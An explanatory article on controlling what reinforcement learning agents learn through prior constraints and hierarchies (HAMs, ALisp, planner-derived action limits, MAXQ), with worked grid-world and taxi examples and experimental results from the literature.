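# Hierarchical structure and prior constraints as a means of controlling what reinforcement learning agents learn

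## Learning agents, policies and what it means to control them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It acts, receives a numerical score rather than the right answer, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that has scored well. Engineers have used this method to train programs to play backgammon and Atari games and to control robots. The agent's behaviour is hard to foresee because the designer specifies only how it is scored. A designer who wants more control can write part of the behaviour in advance, usually by splitting the task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and leave only some of the decisions to learning. Whether this gives predictable control depends on what one wants to predict.

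### A room with three doors

In this example, a robot starts in the top left cell of a room with ten cells, laid out in two rows of five. The near door is in the top wall, above the third cell of the upper row, and the far door is in the right-hand wall, at the end of the lower row. Each gives a reward of 10. The small door is in the bottom wall, under the first cell of the lower row, and gives a reward of 4. Going through any door ends the run, or episode.

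Each cell is a state. In every state the robot has the same four actions: up, down, left and right. A move into solid wall leaves it where it was. The robot gets its rewards at the doors, and every other move has a reward of zero. The transition probabilities give, for each state and action, the chance of landing in each possible next state. In this room the outcome of every move is certain, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. Researchers usually test agents in less predictable worlds. Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* uses a maze in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise sends the agent at a right angle to the intended direction. Sutton, Precup and Singh's *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999) uses a four-room grid in which a move goes the intended way two-thirds of the time.

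A problem of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes as the most commonly accepted formalism in the field. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

Rewards that arrive later count for less. The discount factor, γ, sets the rate: with γ = 0.9, each extra step reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The near door is three moves from the start, so from there it is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 (a reward on the first move is not discounted). The far door takes six moves and is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The small door takes two and is worth 3.6. The return is the discounted total of the rewards, and the agent's task is to make the expected return as large as possible.

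A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each one. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from every state if the agent follows that policy from then on. The same state can therefore have very different values under different policies. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a five-by-five grid in which the best cell has a value of 8.8 if the agent moves at random and 24.4 if it moves as well as possible. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state, written V*. At least one optimal policy always exists, and often there are several.

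### How the agent learns

A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knows Q*, the Q-values of an optimal policy, can look up its current cell and take the action with the highest Q-value, without needing a map of the room.

Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and after every move it corrects one entry:

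Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, and the step size α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

Suppose all entries start at zero and α is 1. The robot wanders down through the small door, and the entry for "down" in the bottom left cell becomes 4. The next time the robot steps down from the start, the entry for "down" in the start cell becomes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Value spreads backwards from the reward, one cell at a time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the same process in a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the end. The entries for moving towards the reward reach 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in three successive episodes.

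An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would now use the small door forever and never find anything better, so it has to explore. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (for each entry, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite). The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Convergence can fail when the agent represents its Q-values in some other way, such as with a neural network.

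### The policy space and how a restriction shrinks it

The policy space is the set of all policies that a learning process can reach. Counting the deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, gives a fair idea of its size, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies.

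If the designer forbids "up" and "left" everywhere, two actions remain in each of the ten cells. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, about one in a thousand of the original number. Such a limit, set before learning begins, is a prior constraint. Parr and Russell give almost exactly this example, a small program that has the agent choose repeatedly between right and down. A prior constraint can also be much milder. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a can-collecting robot may search, wait or recharge when its battery is low, but the designers left out "recharge" when the battery is full because it would always be foolish. This reduces the number of policies from nine to six.

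In the room with three doors, one can follow each of the 1,024 permitted policies from the start and see where it goes.

| Where the robot ends up | Moves needed | Value at the start | Permitted policies that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Far door | 6 | 5.9 | 80 |
| Small door | 2 | 3.6 | 256 |
| Pushing against a wall for ever | – | 0 | 688 |

### Choices that last several steps

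Hierarchies require extending the MDP to allow a single choice to last several steps, as when an agent chooses a designer's routine such as "run right until a wall stops you". The extended problem is called a semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, which *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) defines as an MDP whose actions last a variable number of steps. For each state and action, an SMDP specifies the expected discounted reward collected while the action runs, and the joint probabilities of where it ends and how long it takes.

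The learning rule barely changes. If a choice o lasts k steps and collects discounted reward r, the SMDP version of Q-learning that Sutton and colleagues describe is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The only new element is the power k, which discounts the value for the time that passed. Running right from the start takes four steps and ends in the top right cell. The far door is two moves from there, so that cell is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the run is worth 0.9⁴ × 9, again about 5.9.

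If the robot may only run right or down, each time until a wall stops it, it makes decisions in just three cells: the start and the two right-hand corners. That leaves 2³ = 8 policies, one of which reaches the far door.

A designer can influence a learning agent in three broad ways. The first is to restrict its policies, as a hierarchical abstract machine does by fixing parts of a program and leaving the other choices open. The second is to add behaviours such as options, which are ready-made courses of action the agent can choose alongside its basic moves. The third is to change the reward, for instance by giving a little extra for progress. This is known as reward shaping, and it leaves every policy available.

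### Three things a designer may want to predict

Control can mean that the designer knows what the agent will never do, which of the permitted policies it will learn, or how good the results will be. A method may provide one of these kinds of control without the others. The maze robots, simulated drivers and other systems that follow are judged on all three.

The designer can most easily establish what the agent will never do. No permitted policy moves up, so the robot will never choose to leave by the near door. The designer can see this from the restriction before any training, and it holds even while the agent explores, provided the random moves also come from the permitted list. However, the restriction limits only what the robot chooses, and its choices determine what happens only if its moves are reliable. If its moves slipped as they do in Parr and Russell's maze, a robot that chose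 "right" beneath the near door would occasionally move up and out instead.

It is much harder to predict which permitted policy the agent will learn. Watkins and Dayan note that their theorem extends to problems where the available actions differ from state to state, so in principle a restricted Q-learner finds the best values its restriction allows. In the room example, those values lead the robot to the far door. Five routes to that door are equally good, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the robot will take, because several policies can be optimal under the same unique optimal Q-values. The learned policy also depends on settings unrelated to the restriction, such as the discount factor γ. When γ is below about 0.8, the reward at the far door is discounted so heavily that the small door becomes the best permitted goal.

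The length of training also affects what the robot learns. Once the robot prefers "down" in the starting cell, an ε of 0.1 makes it step right from there in about one episode in twenty, and each visit to the far door passes its value back by at most one more cell. A short run can easily end with the robot still using the small door. On larger problems, training normally ends before the agent has learned an optimal policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says that learning one "in practice … rarely happens". Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and the same chapter points out that a program of exceptional skill might still make very bad decisions in positions that never come up against expert players. Good play in familiar states is therefore weak evidence about what such an agent has learned to do in other states.

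A restriction limits how good the learned policy can be. Under the right-or-down rule, nothing the robot learns can be worth more than 5.9 at the start. The rule doesn't guarantee a useful minimum, because 688 of the permitted policies earn nothing. To raise the minimum, the designer must also exclude bad policies. At the extreme, this means fixing every choice, which leaves nothing to learn. Parr and Russell's language covers the whole range, from no constraint to a fully specified solution.

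### Where the lost value goes

When a restricted agent does worse than the best conceivable agent, the loss has two sources, and a simple identity separates them:

V* − V(learned) = [V* − V*(permitted)] + [V*(permitted) − V(learned)]

V*(permitted) is the value of the best policy that the restriction allows. Sutton and colleagues define the same quantity for an agent confined to a limited set of options, and note that it may be less than V*. The first bracket is the value the agent would lose to the constraint even if it learned perfectly. The second is the further value it loses by not learning the best permitted policy. All the values must refer to the same starting state and the same reward.

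The robot that obeys the right-or-down rule and has settled on the small door has a total loss of 8.1 − 3.6 = 4.5. Of this, 8.1 − 5.9 = 2.2 is due to the rule and 5.9 − 3.6 = 2.3 is the shortfall. More training can recover the 2.3, but the designer would have to change the rule to recover the 2.2.

How much a constraint lowers performance depends on whether a good policy survives, so the number of policies removed is a poor guide. Forbidding "up" in just one cell, the one beneath the near door, leaves 786,432 of the original 1,048,576 policies but already lowers performance by the full 2.2. Tightening the constraint to the right-or-down rule, and then to the eight policies of the running robot, lowers it no further.

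Tighter constraints tend to lower the best performance an agent can achieve, but they also tend to narrow the gap between that best and what the agent actually learns, since it has less to find out. The gap does not always narrow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a hierarchy can make learning worse than having none if its subgoals are badly chosen or its low-level skills do not reliably carry out what the higher level commands.

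On a realistic problem nobody knows V*, and often nobody knows V*(permitted) either. Experimenters usually compare a restricted learner with an unrestricted one instead, but the unrestricted learner also falls short of its optimum. If it settles on the small door while the restricted robot finds the far one, the restricted robot scores 5.9 and the unrestricted one 3.6. The restriction still lowers the best achievable value by 2.2, but the comparison doesn't show this because the unrestricted robot failed to find the best policy.

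The identity also measures loss only by the reward as written, which may leave out things the designer cares about. Suppose the near door opens onto a staircase that would wreck the robot, and the designer forbade "up" for that reason without including the staircase in the reward. The identity still gives a loss of 2.2, though the designer has lost nothing they wanted.

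## A maze robot whose program leaves some choices open

Parr and Russell wanted designers to be able to write much richer restrictions than the one-line right-or-down rule for the ten-cell room. In 1997 they introduced the hierarchical abstract machine, or HAM, a partial program that leaves some choices open. They tried it on a maze with about 3,600 states and hallways full of obstacles. The robot starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 5 at the goal. The discount factor is 0.999, so a reward 500 moves away keeps about 60% of its value.

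### The navigation program

A HAM consists of finite-state machines, programs that are always in one of a fixed number of states and move between them by rule. Machine states come in four kinds. An action state makes the robot do something, such as step right. A call state starts another machine as a subroutine, and a stop state ends the current machine and returns control to its caller. A choice state has several possible next states, and the robot learns which one to choose.

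The program for the maze has three levels. The top level is a machine that makes a single choice, the direction of travel. It runs at the start and again at every intersection or corner. The second level has one machine for each direction, which drives the robot along the hallway. When the robot meets an obstacle, that machine enters a choice state with four strategies, two that back away from the obstacle and two that follow a wall around it. The third level turns the chosen strategy into single steps.

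The robot also has a short-range sonar for obstacles in the neighbouring squares and a long-range one for intersections and hallway ends. The program uses them to remove pointless choices. At the start, for example, the long-range sonar detects a wall to the north, so the program leaves north out of the choices.

The program rules out many behaviours. For example, a robot halfway along a clear hallway cannot decide to turn round, because it has no choice to make until it meets an obstacle or the hallway ends. But the program does not refer to the layout of this maze or the position of the goal. Parr notes in his 1998 thesis, *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, that the same HAM would work in any navigation problem with similar sensors.

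### A smaller problem made of choice points

To find the best way to fill in the choices, Parr and Russell combine the program and the maze into a new decision problem. Each state pairs the robot's place in the maze with its place in the program, because the best response to an obstacle can depend on whether the robot is travelling east or north. A machine with two callers counts as two separate machines, and no machine may call itself, so that the place in the program always shows which machines are running.

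In most of these pairs, the program determines the next step. The robot makes decisions only at choice points, the pairs in which the machine is in a choice state. Parr and Russell prove that one can delete all the other pairs and keep an SMDP whose only states are the choice points. Each choice lasts until the robot reaches the next choice point. The best policy for this smaller problem is hierarchically optimal, meaning that it is the best policy the HAM permits. Its calculated value equals the reward the robot can expect in the original maze.

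A robot that doesn't know the maze's transition probabilities can learn in the smaller problem directly. HAMQ-learning keeps Q-values for choice points only. Between them it maintains two running totals, the discounted reward R and the accumulated discount D, which start at 0 and 1. After every move with reward r,

R ← R + D r, and then D ← γ D

At the next choice point it corrects the entry for the previous choice:

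Q([s, m], c) ← Q([s, m], c) + α [ R + D max Q([s′, m′], c′) − Q([s, m], c) ]

Here s and m are the robot's position and machine state at the previous choice point, c is the choice it made there, and the primed symbols refer to the new choice point. The update is SMDP Q-learning with D in place of γᵏ. Suppose the robot chooses a hallway and meets an obstacle after twelve moves without reward. D is then 0.999¹², or about 0.988. If the highest entry at the obstacle is 4, the update moves the entry for that hallway towards about 3.95.

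Parr and Russell proved that, for any finite MDP and any HAM, HAMQ-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal choice at every choice point, given suitable exploration and suitably shrinking step sizes. These choices are optimal only among the policies the program permits, so the theorem holds even for a badly designed program and doesn't guarantee that the learned policy will be good. It also doesn't give a number of steps after which a designer can stop training.

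### How much faster the robot learned

Parr and Russell first gave the computer a full model of the maze and ran policy iteration, a planning method that evaluates a policy, improves it and repeats until the policy stops changing. Solving the original problem took 4,544 seconds. Building the reduced problem took 866 seconds and solving it took 185, less than a quarter of the original time in total. Parr describes the resulting policies as nearly optimal, so the program's restrictions did little to reduce their quality.

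The difference was larger when the robot had to learn. Ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level that HAMQ-learning reached after 270,000, and it was still behind after 20,000,000. The unrestricted robot trailed only because it hadn't finished learning. Parr attributes its slowness partly to blind search. A robot using ordinary Q-learning can spend a long time wandering around the top left corner, whereas a HAM robot that enters a hallway keeps going to the end and so sees much of the maze early. The HAM robot also has fewer Q-values to learn.

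These results come from one maze, with the learning curves averaged over ten runs. Parr and Russell say that the speed-up reflects the knowledge they put into the HAM. The iteration counts don't include the work of writing the HAM, which had 37 machines.

### A restriction that costs four moves, or the whole task

In some simple worlds, the right-or-down rule reduces the return the robot can get. One example is a grid of six rows and four columns in which a step down from row 6 leads to row 1, and a step up from row 1 leads to row 6. The robot starts in row 2 of the first column, and the goal is in row 1 of the last. Moves are reliable, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

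The shortest route takes three moves right and one up, and is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. A robot that can only move right or down has to reach row 1 the long way round, with five moves down, so its best route takes eight moves and is worth 4.8. HAMQ-learning will converge to an eight-move route, as the theorem guarantees, and the loss of 2.5 is due entirely to the rule.

If a wall is added along the bottom edge of the grid, the four-move route is still open, but no permitted policy reaches the goal and every permitted policy has value zero. The theorem still holds. The correct value of every entry in the table is 0, so all choices tie for best and the robot already has an optimal permitted policy before it makes a move.

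This failure would be hard to spot from the training record, because a robot that can never reach the goal receives the same reward as one that hasn't found it yet. The natural response is to train for longer, which cannot help. A designer with a map can check beforehand whether the program permits any route to the goal. If the robot's moves were slippery, the failure would be even harder to spot, because the robot would sometimes reach the goal by accident.

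If the best policy a HAM permits isn't good enough, Parr suggests that designers add choice points, write better machines or, failing that, return to the full problem with what the robot learned under the HAM as a starting point. For the last case, he proves that if the robot may jump at each square to whichever place in the program has the highest value there, the resulting policy is at least as good as the HAM's best. This is useful if the program was only there to speed up learning, but if the designer meant it as a prohibition, the jumps may break the sequence of behaviour it was supposed to enforce.

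### A flawed routine and a way out

The maze program contains a bad component, a very simple wall-following routine. The robot gets trapped when it uses this routine at obstacles that are concave in the direction of travel, like a cup with its opening towards the robot. The back-off routine can get past any obstacle in this maze, but it sometimes retreats unnecessarily, so a robot that relied on it alone would waste time at many obstacles that aren't cups.

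Parr and Russell used a choice state to let the robot select either wall-following or backing off, so they didn't have to know where the cups were. Each choice point includes the robot's position, so the robot can learn which routine to use at each obstacle. In front of a cup, it learns a lower value for wall-following than for backing off. The right-or-down machine also has choices, but no combination of them moves the robot up.

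The robot can learn to avoid a routine that traps it only if that routine eventually stops. HAMQ-learning updates the value of a choice when the robot reaches the next choice point, so it would never lower the value of choosing a routine that circled forever. A routine that might get stuck therefore needs some way to stop, such as a time limit.

### A richer language and a robot that loitered

HAMs are laborious to write. Four directions of travel require four nearly identical machines, and a check that applies everywhere, such as "clean the camera lens when it is dirty", has to follow every state of every machine. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) added parameters, interrupts, aborts and memory variables to the language. Andre and Russell were already building the language into Lisp, which led to ALisp. They tested it on a problem with 38,400 states,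 in which a robot in a building delivers mail, patrols four places for occasional rewards, keeps its battery charged and decides how fast to drive. This took 9 machines in the new language, compared with 63 in the old one, and the 1997 maze took 7 instead of 37.

Equivalent programs in the two languages permit the same behaviour, and agents learn equally fast with either. In the mail building, either version reduces the number of Q-values to learn from 307,200 to 15,800. The advantage of the newer language is that people can more easily write the program and work out what it allows.

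Even with nine machines, the program did not make the robot behave as Andre and Russell expected. They had assumed that it would patrol whenever there was no mail. But the rewards penalized late deliveries enough that it was best to wait in the mail room until something arrived, and the trained robots did so. The patrol routine still called the navigation routine with a destination, as written, but the navigation routine left the choice of route open, and the robots learned routes that stayed in the mail room. Andre and Russell had taken "navigate to B" to mean arriving at B, but the program did not require the robot to arrive there.

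Andre and Russell then tightened the program to prevent loitering. The robot travelled to its destinations as intended and, as they had expected, its policy was now suboptimal. They present this as a natural debugging cycle in which the designer inspects the learned behaviour and adjusts the program. This is reasonable in a simulated building, but the designer learns what the program permitted only after the robot has done it.

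### Skipping choices between which nothing happens

Deep hierarchies often produce several choices in a row with no action in between. A robot might first choose to drive fast, and then choose to go east, before it has moved at all. Bai and Russell (2017), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions*, call the step between two such choices an internal transition. It takes no time, earns no reward and has a certain outcome, so there is nothing to estimate:

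Q(s, choose speed, fast) = max over directions d of Q(s, choose direction at fast speed, d)

Ordinary HAMQ-learning learns both sides of this equation by trial and error. Bai and Russell's version, HAMQ-INT, detects when the clock has not advanced between two choice points, stores the link, and from then on calculates the left side from the right. HAMQ-INT permits the same policies, so it can reduce only the loss from incomplete learning.

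They tested it in simulated football, with three keepers trying to hold the ball against two takers. The program sends a keeper without the ball to intercept it if that keeper can reach it fastest. A keeper with the ball chooses between passing and holding, and the others choose whether to stay or move, and where. A rival learner had a hand-written routine for running into open space, but the HAM keepers had to learn to do this themselves. The HAM keepers overtook the rival learner after about 15 hours of training, and HAMQ-INT performed best.

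Positions on the pitch are continuous, so Bai and Russell approximated the Q-values instead of storing them in a table. The 1997 convergence theorem does not cover approximated Q-values. Approximation does not affect the fixed parts of the program, so the fastest keeper intercepts the ball however badly the learning goes.

### Restrictions derived from a plan

All these designers wrote their restrictions by hand. In *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016) use a planner to generate the restrictions. The designer supplies a rough model of the world, without probabilities or costs. The planner finds the shortest plan that reaches the goal, then all plans up to one and a half times as long. It discards plans with obviously useless steps, such as loops. In each state, the robot may take any action that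 appears there in at least one remaining plan, and it learns which of these actions is best in the real world.

The program limited the robot to 53 of the grid's 400 cells and 106 of 1,526 possible actions. Its average return over the first five episodes was about −100, compared with −2,250 for an unrestricted learner. A door on the shortest route was always closed at first but opened more often over time, until that route became the best one. The restricted robot switched to it, but the unrestricted one still had not after 800 episodes, because it would have needed eight consecutive exploratory steps in the same direction.

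What happens when the model is wrong depends on the kind of error. Wrong costs do little harm. The method keeps an action if its value in the model is within a set margin of the best value there:

q(s, a) ≥ v(s) − t(s)

The model can therefore rank the actions incorrectly, as long as the truly best action falls within the margin t, and learning then corrects the ranking.

Learning can also make up for an error in a model of what actions do. In one simulation, the model included asking as a way for a robot to get a door opened, but nobody was in the building to ask. A robot that only planned would sometimes pick a closed door and wait there until time ran out. The robot that combined planning and learning lost 30 seconds at each attempt and eventually tried another route. In all ten simulations it found the best route, and did so again each time Leonetti and colleagues changed which doors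 were open.

An error that pushes the best action outside the margin is more serious, because the robot cannot learn to choose an action it is not allowed to try. Leonetti and colleagues acknowledge that their method may never discover the optimal policy. As a partial remedy, when the robot ends up in a state for which no plan lists an action, it plans again and adds the new actions to the permitted ones.

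This remedy can fail in the six-row grid. Suppose the bottom edge is open again and there is a wall between rows 1 and 2 that is missing from the model. The planner finds the four-move route and keeps plans of up to six moves, which excludes the eight-move route that works. The robot tries to move up, hits the wall and stays in the same state, where "up" is still on the list, so nothing triggers a new plan. It escapes only if its sensors record the wall as part of the state, as they did for the doors in the experiments. A limit of twice the shortest length would have included the eight-move route, but it would have required more planning and more exploration.

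Leonetti and colleagues also ran the method on a real office robot for about two weeks. One task was to find a person who was often out or had the door closed. The robot learned to go to a colleague's office and ask him instead, because he was reliably there. A robot that only planned failed in most attempts.

The method tells a designer less than a hand-written HAM would about what the robot will never do, because the set of permitted actions can grow during operation. On the office robot, planning also stopped after ten seconds, so the permitted actions depended partly on which plans the computer had found by then.

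### Coding agents as authors of the program

More recent systems have changed who writes the program and how its open choices are made. *Discovering Temporal Structure* treats HAMs as an early form of programmatic reinforcement learning. It also describes later work in which a program in a specialised language guides lower-level learning agents. In 2026, language models that write code took over part of the designer's role.

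In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes the outline of a game character's policy and leaves holes in it. A search program fills each hole by testing short expressions in the game and keeping those that score well. Across 14 games, this combination worked much better than either the coding agent or the search alone. The finished policy is a short program that a designer can read and edit.

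The resulting behaviour can still be surprising. In one game, a mouse collects cheese and can press a button that produces more. Under the policy that Gumin and colleagues obtained, the mouse goes to the button, presses it until cheese fills the map, and only then eats. As with the robot in the mail room, the behaviour follows from the reward and from what the program left open, but here a designer could find it by reading the policy.

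*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) separates the fixed and open parts more strictly. Craftax is a survival game in which a character gathers resources and descends through dangerous levels. The navigation, crafting and survival routines stay fixed. For each new task, a program developed by coding agents writes one control rule, which ranks below the survival and safety rules. Some tasks require the character to keep a reserve, such as two pieces of coal, and a filter blocks any action that would spend it.

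Without the filter or the new control rules, the original policy broke the reserve requirements 164 times in 1,536 runs. Adding the filter alone eliminated violations, but the policy completed only 36.2% of the tasks. Adding the new control rules as well raised completion to 71.3%, still without a violation in 7,680 runs. Gallego found during development that the reserves protected by the filter often blocked crafting, so the control rules had to make the character gather extra material to build its tools without using what it was required to keep.

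## Subtasks learned separately: a taxi and a two-room maze

To write a HAM, the designer has to work out how the agent should go about each part of a task. It is often easier to state what each part should achieve, and Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, builds a hierarchy from such statements. In his method, MAXQ, the designer divides a task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends and which actions it may use. The agent then learns policies for all the subtasks at the same time.

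### The taxi and its subtasks

Dietterich's main example is a taxi in a five-by-five grid. Four of the squares are marked red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to one of them. The taxi has six actions: a move in each of the four directions, Pickup and Putdown. The reward is −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery and −10 for trying to pick up or put down where this isn't possible. There is no discounting, and the episode ends with the delivery.

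| Subtask | What it can call | When it is over |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Get, Put | The taxi has delivered the passenger |
| Get | Navigate to the passenger, Pickup | The passenger is in the taxi |
| Put | Navigate to the destination, Putdown | The passenger is no longer in the taxi |
| Navigate(t) | North, South, East, West | The taxi is at square t |

This tree limits the policy space from the first step of training. A subtask can use only the actions on its list, so the taxi never tries to pick anyone up or put anyone down while it is navigating. Once a subtask has started, it runs until it reaches one of its end states, unless a subtask above it ends first. Put's policy can therefore consist only of complete trips to the destination and attempts at Putdown. Root also cannot start a subtask that is already over, so an empty taxi never tries to put a passenger down.

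Put can still call Putdown anywhere, so a taxi in training will try to drop its passenger in the wrong place until it learns from the penalties. A HAM could prevent this by making the drive come before the drop-off. A HAM can also end a routine after a set number of steps, whereas a MAXQ subtask ends only when the world reaches a certain state.

### How the values add up

MAXQ splits the value of a choice into two parts. If subtask i calls a in state s, then

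Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent can expect while a is running. C(i, s, a), the completion value, is the reward it can expect from the moment a ends until i ends. If a is itself a subtask, the same formula one level down gives V(a, s). At the bottom of the tree, a is a single action and V(a, s) is its expected immediate reward.

Suppose that the taxi is one square south of red, where the passenger is waiting, and that the passenger wants to go to blue. The taxi needs one move to reach red, one action to pick the passenger up, seven moves to reach blue and one action to put the passenger down. That is ten actions and a reward of 20, so the state is worth 10. Dietterich shows how the same number comes out of the tree, from the bottom up:

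- The move north costs 1, so V(North) = −1.
- After that move Navigate has nothing left to do, so its completion value is 0.
- After Navigate, Get still needs the pick-up, so its completion value is −1.
- After Get, Root still needs eight actions and then receives 20, so its completion value is 12.

The sum is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

The agent learns completion values in much the same way as a Q-learner learns Q-values. When a has run for N steps and ended in state s′, the agent makes the correction

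C(i, s, a) ← C(i, s, a) + α [ γᴺ V(i, s′) − C(i, s, a) ]

where V(i, s′) is the highest value among the choices that i has in s′. In the taxi task γ is 1.

### What a subtask can ignore

Splitting up the values this way makes the table larger. An ordinary Q-learner needs 3,000 entries for the taxi, one for each of six actions in each of 500 states. Dietterich counts 14,000 for MAXQ. Navigate accounts for 8,000 of these because it needs a value for every combination of state, direction and target.

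Most of those entries are duplicates. A taxi driving to the red square should take the same route whether or not it has a passenger, and wherever the passenger wants to go. Navigate therefore depends only on the taxi's square and its target, which reduces its entries to 400. Root needs only 16 completion values for Get, one for each combination of pick-up square and destination, because Get always ends with the taxi at the pick-up square, wherever it began. All such reductions together bring the total down to 632. Dietterich gives five conditions under which a subtask can safely ignore part of the state, and proves that learning still converges when they hold.

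Leaving out information that affects a subtask's rewards makes those rewards unpredictable. Dietterich's example is a taxi with a fuel tank and a reward of −20 for running out of fuel. If Navigate ignores the fuel level, the same move from the same square sometimes brings a reward of −1 and sometimes a much larger penalty, and nothing in its table can account for the difference. This happens even though the fuel level seems irrelevant to Navigate, since no choice of direction can fill the tank. His solution is for the designer to divide the reward by hand, so that Navigate receives the penalty for moving and Root, which can choose to refuel, receives the penalty for an empty tank.

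### The taxi experiments

For the experiments, Dietterich added two kinds of randomness to the taxi task. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Once the taxi had driven one square with the passenger on board, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3. He chose the second because the tree is poorly suited to it. Navigate runs until it reaches its target, so a taxi that follows the tree cannot turn round as soon as the passenger changes destination.

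He compared ordinary Q-learning with three versions of MAXQ: one in which every subtask used the full state, one in which subtasks ignored the parts of the state they did not need, and one that also departed from the hierarchy late in training. He tuned each version separately, trying nine schedules for reducing exploration, and averaged the results over 100 training runs.

All the MAXQ versions did better than ordinary Q-learning at the start, because the tree ruled out many of the worst mistakes. Ordinary Q-learning then overtook the version with the full state, so the restrictions alone did not make learning faster overall. The version that ignored irrelevant information reached the best performance the tree allows after about 40,000 steps, and ordinary Q-learning needed roughly twice as many to get that far. But ordinary Q-learning went on improving until it reached the true optimum,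 which the taxi that obeyed the tree could not do. The constraint lowers the best achievable performance by V* − V*(permitted).

A second experiment gives a rough measure of this drawback. The agent had to travel between random squares of a ten-by-ten maze, and its subtasks sent it from landmark to landmark. MAXQ with reduced states learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning, but its finished policy needed about two more moves per trip.

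### Two doors that look the same

Navigate has only one end state for each target. When a subtask can end in several places, another kind of loss appears, which Dietterich demonstrates with a two-room maze. The robot starts in the left room, and the goal is in the right one. An upper door and a lower door connect the rooms. The robot can move reliably north, south and east, and each move gives a reward of −1. The two subtasks are "leave the room" and "go to the goal".

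The goal is two moves away from just beyond the upper door and six from just beyond the lower one, so arriving through the upper door is worth −2 and arriving through the lower one is worth −6. But the subtask "leave the room" ends as soon as the robot goes through either door, and both doors count equally in its definition. The best policy for this subtask is therefore to take the nearer door.

Suppose the robot is one move from the square in front of the lower door and three moves from the one in front of the upper door. Going through a door takes one more move. The robot leaves by the lower door after two moves, needs six more to reach the goal, and gets −8. If it had used the upper door, it would have needed four moves to leave the room and two more to reach the goal, for a total of −6.

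The robot's policy is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask is solved as well as possible on its own, given the policies learned for its own subtasks. It is not hierarchically optimal, because the same tree permits a better policy, which uses the upper door. In Dietterich's everyday example, someone who needs milk and camera film may do best to buy the milk at a more distant shop that also sells film, even though a nearer shop would be the right choice for milk alone.

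The tree permits the optimal policy here, so the constraint itself causes no loss. The entire loss of 2 is in the other bracket of the identity, V*(permitted) − V(learned). Longer training could recover that part of the loss in the ten-cell room, but not in the two-room maze, because there the algorithm has already found the recursively optimal policy, which is what it is designed to find.

Dietterich accepts this weaker goal so that subtasks do not depend on their surroundings. Once the robot has learned to leave the room by the nearest door, it can use that skill wherever the goal is. HAMQ-learning would choose the right door, but the part of the program that leaves the room would then have to take the goal's position into account, and the robot would have to learn separate values for each position. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) suggests a compromise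 in which the designer passes the relevant facts to selected subtasks as parameters. The robot could then learn "leave the room for a goal at the top" and "leave the room for a goal at the bottom" as separate skills, though each extra parameter value adds another subtask to learn.

The behavior of a subtask learned without regard to the rest of the task is also easier to predict. Andre and Russell's mail robots stayed in the mail room because their navigation routine learned routes that suited the task as a whole. A MAXQ subtask with a penalty for every move and a single end state would have learned to drive to its destination, whether or not the trip helped with the whole task.

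Dietterich's convergence theorem is also more specific than the one for HAMs. Two equally good policies for a subtask may end in different places and so leave the parent task with different problems, so he has the designer fix an order in which the agent breaks ties. There is then exactly one recursively optimal policy, and MAXQ learning converges to it with probability 1, given suitable exploration and step sizes. A designer could in principle work out that policy in advance, but only by solving the whole problem.

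### Pseudo-rewards and the knowledge they require

The designer can make "leave the room" favour the better door by adding a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that counts only inside the subtask and depends on how the subtask ends. If the pseudo-reward is −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, the robot's total is −4 − 2 = −6 for the upper door and −2 − 6 = −8 for the lower, so it goes up. With these values, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal.

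The agent has to keep pseudo-rewards separate from real ones, or they would be included in the subtask's value to its parent task. MAXQ therefore learns two sets of completion values, one with pseudo-rewards and one without. The agent uses the first set to choose actions within the subtask and the second to calculate the subtask's value to its parent.

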